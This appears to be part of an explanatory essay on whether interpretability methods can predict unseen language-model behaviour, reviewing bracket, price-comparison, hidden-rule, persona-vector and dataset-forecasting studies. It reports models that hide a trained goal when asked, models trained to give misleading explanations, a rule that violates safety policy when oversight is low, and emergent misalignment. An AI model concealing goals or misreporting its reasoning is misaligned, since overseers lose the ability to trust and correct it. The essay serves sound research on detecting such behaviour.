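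Their stronger argument is that some faults are almost impossible to find by testing only a model's replies. If a particular sixteen-digit number makes a model misbehave, testers will probably never try it, but researchers who examine the model's mechanism at least have a chance of finding it. Anthropic reports a less extreme case, in which researchers had trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal. The model tended not to reveal the goal when they asked, but they found features connected with it.

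A partial explanation can also rule out mistaken theories. The ablation experiments showed that the addition network did not get its test answers from memory, and the rhyming study refuted the idea that the model never looks beyond the next word. A surprised designer often has several theories about the cause, each with a different remedy, and eliminating one can save her from retraining the model for the wrong reason. However, most interpretability methods require access to the weights and activations. Companies keep these secret for many of their strongest models, so when one of those models surprises the public, usually only the company that made it can use most of these methods.

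## Can interpretability predict behaviour nobody has yet seen?

Interpretability can sometimes predict behaviour that nobody has yet seen, but the clearest successes come from tiny models, and the forecasts for larger ones are much rougher. A designer may want to know how a finished model will treat a new kind of input, or how a planned round of training will change a model. Both tasks are harder than explaining a surprising behaviour after it has appeared, because she can't use the behaviour itself to work out where to look.

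### Two rules for brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to accept or reject strings of brackets. In half of the training strings the brackets nested properly, as in a formula. The other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Two rules fit all of these strings:

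- the counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones
- the nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones

The training data therefore underspecify the rule. The string `())(()` separates the two:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Opening minus closing so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

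The string has three opening and three closing brackets, so the counting rule accepts it. The nesting rule rejects it because closing brackets outnumber opening ones at the third bracket. No string of this kind appeared in training.

All 270 models judged at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. The researchers then tried 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets that did not nest correctly. Sixty-six models accepted every one, 28 rejected at least 90% of them, and the rest fell in between. Eighteen models seemed to accept a string if and only if it began with an opening bracket. They can't have used that rule on familiar strings, because they would have misjudged half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training, and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. In some cases, changing only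 the random seed or the order of the training data changed a model's score on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points.

To forecast which rule a model would use, the researchers looked at its *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions. Each head gives every position a weight that sets how much the head draws on it. The models gave their verdict at a marker at the end of the string, so the researchers examined the weights the heads used at that marker. Some heads gave positions where the running total was negative either more weight than all other positions or less. On the familiar string `())(((`, for example, such a head gives the third bracket either the most weight or the least. Counting brackets does not require this distinction. The researchers therefore guessed that if a model had a head that reliably made the distinction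 on familiar strings, the model would apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones.

The guess was good. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings, so finding one was strong evidence for the nesting rule. Not finding one was only weak evidence against it, because about a third of the models that rejected most of the strings had no such head.

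Someone who never looked inside the models could sometimes predict better. On models set aside for testing, the head gave an AUROC of 0.85, meaning an 85% chance of ranking a random nesting model above a random model of another type. A forecaster given only each model's dimensions and weight decay scored 0.95, but it had already seen the results of other models with the same settings. For combinations of depth and weight decay that the forecaster had never seen, its score fell to 0.54, close to guessing, while the head still scored 0.73. A designer who changes her training recipe is also working with settings she hasn't seen, so looking inside the models helps her most when she has little experience with similar ones.

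Li and colleagues then made every head spread its attention evenly, which removes the pattern and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. If the heads had been producing the nesting rule, the models should have followed it less after this ablation. That happened in models whose heads always favoured the positions with a negative total. Other models had heads that switched between favouring those positions and favouring the rest, depending on how the string ended. These models followed the nesting rule more closely after the ablation, so the heads had been interfering with the rule even though they were a sign of it.

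This reversal appears when the researchers sort the heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. The forecast is based on sorting them by their behaviour on familiar strings, and when the researchers did that, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. A quarter of the switching heads behaved differently on the unfamiliar strings, which may explain the discrepancy.

A second experiment gives clearer evidence that a feature inside a model can predict its behaviour without causing it. Li and colleagues examined 79 models that turn statements into questions. A model that correctly moves the main auxiliary verb to the front turns "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A model that moves the first auxiliary instead writes "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Some models had an attention head that focused on the main auxiliary in familiar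 sentences. The presence of this head predicted which rule a model would apply to new sentences, with an AUROC of 0.76, yet ablating it changed the models' behaviour by less than one percentage point on average.

### Does a forecast need the true cause?

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) seems to conflict with this. It found that the best evidence of whether a language model had answered an unfamiliar question correctly came from activations that help cause the answer.

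In one of their tasks, a model must say whether a price, such as $8, falls between two limits, such as $5 and $10. Earlier research had found that models solve this by comparing the price with each limit and combining the results. To find where a model stores the result of such a comparison, researchers copy activations produced by one question into the model's processing of another and check whether the answer changes as this account implies.

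Their best forecasting method reuses this trick. Suppose the question gives prices in lira, and the model answers yes. The researchers copy the activations that should hold the comparison into several dollar questions that the model handles properly. If the model then gives the answers that the copied comparison implies, it probably used its normal method on the lira question, and its answer is probably right. If not, it reached its answer in some other way. The researchers do not need to know the right answer.

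They tested the method mainly on Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They used five tasks and altered each in two ways, for example by adding typing errors or translating the question. On the altered questions, the method's average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods, and it did best on 8 of the 10 alterations.

The price questions show why earlier methods struggled. The researchers trained a probe to recognise correct answers from the activations at the end of the question. It scored 0.96 on familiar dollar questions but only 0.63 when the currency changed, about the same as using the model's confidence. The causal method scored 0.86. The probe had evidently learned signs of success that held only for the questions it was trained on.

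The causal method requires an account of how the model solves the task, which researchers often don't have. On ordinary questions from the MMLU exam, the method scored 0.785, while the model's confidence scored 0.810. Questions about international law and abstract algebra share little except the multiple-choice format, so researchers know very little about any mechanism common to both. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but still predicted its correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

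The two studies are compatible because they forecast different things. Li and colleagues compared many models with similar training, where the same training can produce both a head and a rule. They mention the link between red hair and tolerance of painkillers. Hair colour can help predict a patient's response, but dyeing the hair won't change that response. Huang and colleagues followed one model across different inputs. An activation that plays no part in producing the answer may track whether the answer is correct on familiar inputs, but there is little reason to expect it to do so on others.

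A forecast does not need a true causal account. Li and colleagues defend their approach as a form of *instrumentalism*, the view that science aims to predict what we observe and need not reveal what is really there. But a designer who has only a correlation doesn't know what it depends on, so she has little warning of when it will stop holding. She also can't safely use it to change the model. Removing the switching heads to weaken the nesting rule, for example, might strengthen the rule instead.

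A causal account based on familiar inputs can also mislead a designer. In the bracket models, ablating the heads lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and these effects correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effects on unfamiliar strings. A designer who saw almost no damage on familiar strings might wrongly conclude that the heads were unimportant. Whichever kind of account she has, she needs to test its predictions on new inputs.

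### Forecasting a hidden rule

A forecaster with an interpretability tool may do well only because the behaviour was easy to predict without it. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to measure what the tools add. It gives each of 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter language model a hidden rule for making yes-or-no decisions. Every input lists ten facts, and the rule depends on one to four of them. For example, a model might violate a safety policy only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to give confident explanations based on the wrong facts, and a third were not trained to explain their decisions.

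The forecaster consists of two other language models. One receives ten inputs with the model's decisions and writes down a guess at the rule, and the other applies that rule to 90 more inputs. In some trials the first also receives a tool's output for the same ten inputs. The table gives the average share of decisions predicted correctly, mostly with a margin of error of about two points.

| What the forecaster has besides the ten examples | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | Misleading explanations |
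|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking models to explain themselves worked best when their explanations were truthful. When they weren't, relevance patching helped by about four points. This technique refines methods that estimate how much the decision would change if part of the input changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit, and neither did circuit tracing, which features in much of the best-known research on large models.

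To find the reason, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores that several tools gave each fact. With relevance patching, more than half of the variation in scores came from whether the fact was part of the rule. With most of the other tools, the scores depended more on which fact was being scored. A feature for a car's colour may be active whenever the input mentions colour, even if the model ignores colour when deciding whether to buy the car.

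They also prove a limit on how much any tool can help an ideal forecaster:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I* / 2)

Here *I* is the information, in natural units of about 1.44 bits each, that the tool's output adds about the decision beyond the examples and any explanation. If *I* is zero, the tool is useless to an ideal forecaster, but it can still help a real one by saving it some reasoning. This may account for part of the four points. Zhong and colleagues also tested an ordinary program that was given only the ten examples and the fact that every rule was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests. It scored between 76% and 79%, and in the tests with misleading explanations it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching, so knowing the rule's form was nearly as useful as looking inside the model.

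Forecasts were poor for the hardest rules. When the rule used four facts and the models had no explanation training, the forecaster scored 57% with examples alone and 61% with relevance patching. Always guessing the more common decision could score up to 60%. Relevance patching did help the forecaster identify the right facts, but not the thresholds at which they mattered.

With three examples, relevance patching improved accuracy by about ten points where explanations were missing or misleading, but the advantage shrank as the number of examples grew. A designer who can easily run her model many times may therefore be better off testing it more. Pando is also an easier test than the one Li and colleagues set, because its new inputs are of the same kind as the examples.

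### Traits as directions

Forecasting the effects of training is a different problem, since the designer has only the existing model and the data she plans to use. One promising tool is the *persona vector*, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. It is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice:

**v** = (average activations when the model shows the trait) − (average activations when it suppresses the trait)

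Adding a multiple of **v** to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. If fine-tuning shifts the activations by **b**, the shift in the direction of the trait is **b** · **v** / |**v**|. For example, with two activations, if **v** is (3, 4) and **b** is (2, 1), the activations move 2 units towards the trait.

According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that these vectors predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces. *Where is the Mind?* uses the vectors to explain emergent misalignment. On this account, training on insecure code pushes a model along an existing direction for malice because that is easier than learning a rule about code alone. The paper treats this explanation as confirmed. That seems too strong because, as the previous section described, removing the direction found in a model trained on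 insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice worse.

The vectors seem to exist early enough to be useful. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors taken from early in pre-training still steer the finished model, although they keep changing for some time before they settle. A designer can therefore compute a vector before fine-tuning and expect it to remain relevant afterwards, but only for a trait she has already thought of.

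### Forecasting what a dataset will do

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict such side effects from the dataset itself. Their method runs the untrained model (untrained on the new data, that is) on the examples and averages its activations at the end of each one. It then adds this average to the model's activations while the model answers test questions:

**ã** = **a** + α**h**

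Here **a** is the model's normal activations, **h** is the average for the dataset, and α sets how much of **h** to add. If the altered model starts naming pandas as its favourite animal, the researchers predict that training on the dataset will have the same effect.

They tested this on datasets made to cause subliminal learning, in which the examples looked unrelated to the preference they would create. Neither a keyword search nor a language model that read the data found anything suspicious. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, named each subject before and after training, along with the forecast. The last three columns give the average surprisal per answer for someone who assumed training would change nothing, someone who trusted the forecast, and someone who knew the true rate.

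| Subject | Before | Forecast | After | Bits, assuming no change | Bits, using the forecast | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% | 1.02 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% | 3.36 | 2.16 | 0.12 |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% | 1.99 | 2.48 | 0.21 |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but missed most of the change. A designer who saw it might have expected a mild bias, but the model went on to name Reagan nearly every time. For New York, the method forecast a rise, but the rate collapsed, so assuming no change would have been more accurate. In a larger, 32-billion-parameter model, the method forecast 23.2% for pandas, and the true figure was 63.4%.

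The forecasts also depend heavily on α. Wang and colleagues did not commit to a forecast in advance. They tried values of α between 0 and 8 and reported the best result, which seems to have meant the highest. In one safety test, the forecast rate of unsafe answers was 40.75% with α at 0, 46.9% at 1 and 52.1% at 2, and it collapsed at higher values because the model wrote nonsense. They reported 52.1%, but the true rate after training was 44.85%. Since an α of 0 leaves the model unchanged, a forecaster who always picks the highest result can never predict a fall. If they chose the New York figure in the same way, it was bound to be wrong.

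The method is still useful as a quick warning. For the panda dataset, it took about 450 seconds of computing, compared with about 2,500 for the training itself, and it detected something that reading the data did not reveal. In the Reagan case, even four examples were enough to forecast a rise. But these datasets consisted entirely of examples that promoted the preference. Wang and colleagues expect the task to be harder when such examples are mixed with ordinary ones, as they would be in a real dataset contaminated by accident.

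### From one value to another

Training a model to have traits that a company wants can also have side effects. Training it to be more empathetic, for instance, can make it more likely to endorse conspiracy theories. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (October 2026), Liu, Bhatia and colleagues made the largest attempt so far to predict such effects. They took 66 values from Anthropic's document describing how Claude should behave. For each of 49 of these values, they trained separate copies of four models to follow that value alone, using two training methods, and measured how each copy's behaviour changed on all 66.

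They measured how often a model acts on a value in scenarios where two values conflict. Like Domingues and colleagues, they divided any rise by the largest rise possible, and they divided any fall by the largest fall possible. A rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.5, and a fall from 60% to 30% gives −0.5.

To forecast these effects, they represented each value as a list of numbers and measured how similar each pair of values was. They expected training on one value to strengthen similar values most. They compared the order of the similarities with the order of the actual effects using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.05 when they used written descriptions of the values and 0.45 with the best representations based on activations, including persona vectors. No symmetric measure could have scored much above 0.89, because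 it gives each pair of values a single similarity, whereas training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty.

The gap between 0.05 and 0.45 means that the meaning of two words is a very poor guide to how training will link them in a model. A designer who lists compatible-sounding values can tell almost nothing from the wording about which ones will interfere. But a correlation of 0.45 is still modest. Suppose she wants to know which of two possible side effects will be larger. In a simple statistical model, a correlation of 0.05 gives her a 52% chance of choosing correctly, 0.45 gives her about 65%, and 0.89 would give her about 86%.

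She could use this forecast to decide what to test first. Suppose she trains on one value and can test only 13 of the other 65. In the same simple model, if she tests the 13 least similar values, she will find about five of the 13 that training damages most. If she chose at random, she would find two or three. The forecast helps, but she would still miss more than half of the most damaged values, so it can't replace testing.

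Liu and colleagues also tried the method on sets of values. They trained a model on each of 64 sets of six values, then tested whether it kept to those values after they inserted a reply that violated them into the conversation. Models kept to their values better when the six had similar persona vectors (a rank correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions did not significantly predict this. A designer could therefore compare draft lists before training and favour those whose values have more similar persona vectors, provided they still contain the values she wants.

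### From small models to frontier systems

Several of these methods depend on conditions that frontier developers don't have. Li and colleagues could check their forecast against hundreds of similar models, but a company may train its largest model only once. They also knew in advance which two rules a model might learn, and they expect single attention heads to matter less in larger networks. Huang and colleagues needed to know the mechanism a model uses for a task, and nobody knows this for most of what people ask a chatbot to do. Commercial training also goes through several stages on mixed data, so the effect of one value or dataset may depend on what came before it.

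A competition announced in 2026 should give better evidence about strong models. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) asks entrants to look inside models that have solved an olympiad-level mathematics problem and predict whether they will still solve it after a change, such as different side lengths for a triangle. In a trial on a model with 8 billion parameters, a classifier that read the activations was right 58% of the time (±7.5 points), when guessing would score 50%. A classifier that used signs of the model's confidence as it reasoned scored 69% (± about 10 points). The simpler signal had also done better for Huang and colleagues on the ordinary MMLU questions.

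Liu and colleagues offer one reason to think that some findings will carry over to larger models. They compared which values had similar persona vectors in models from two families, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The rankings agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.84. If the pattern continues at larger sizes, a designer could use a small model to map which values have similar vectors before training a larger one. The map would still be only a rough guide to what training does, as it is in the small models.
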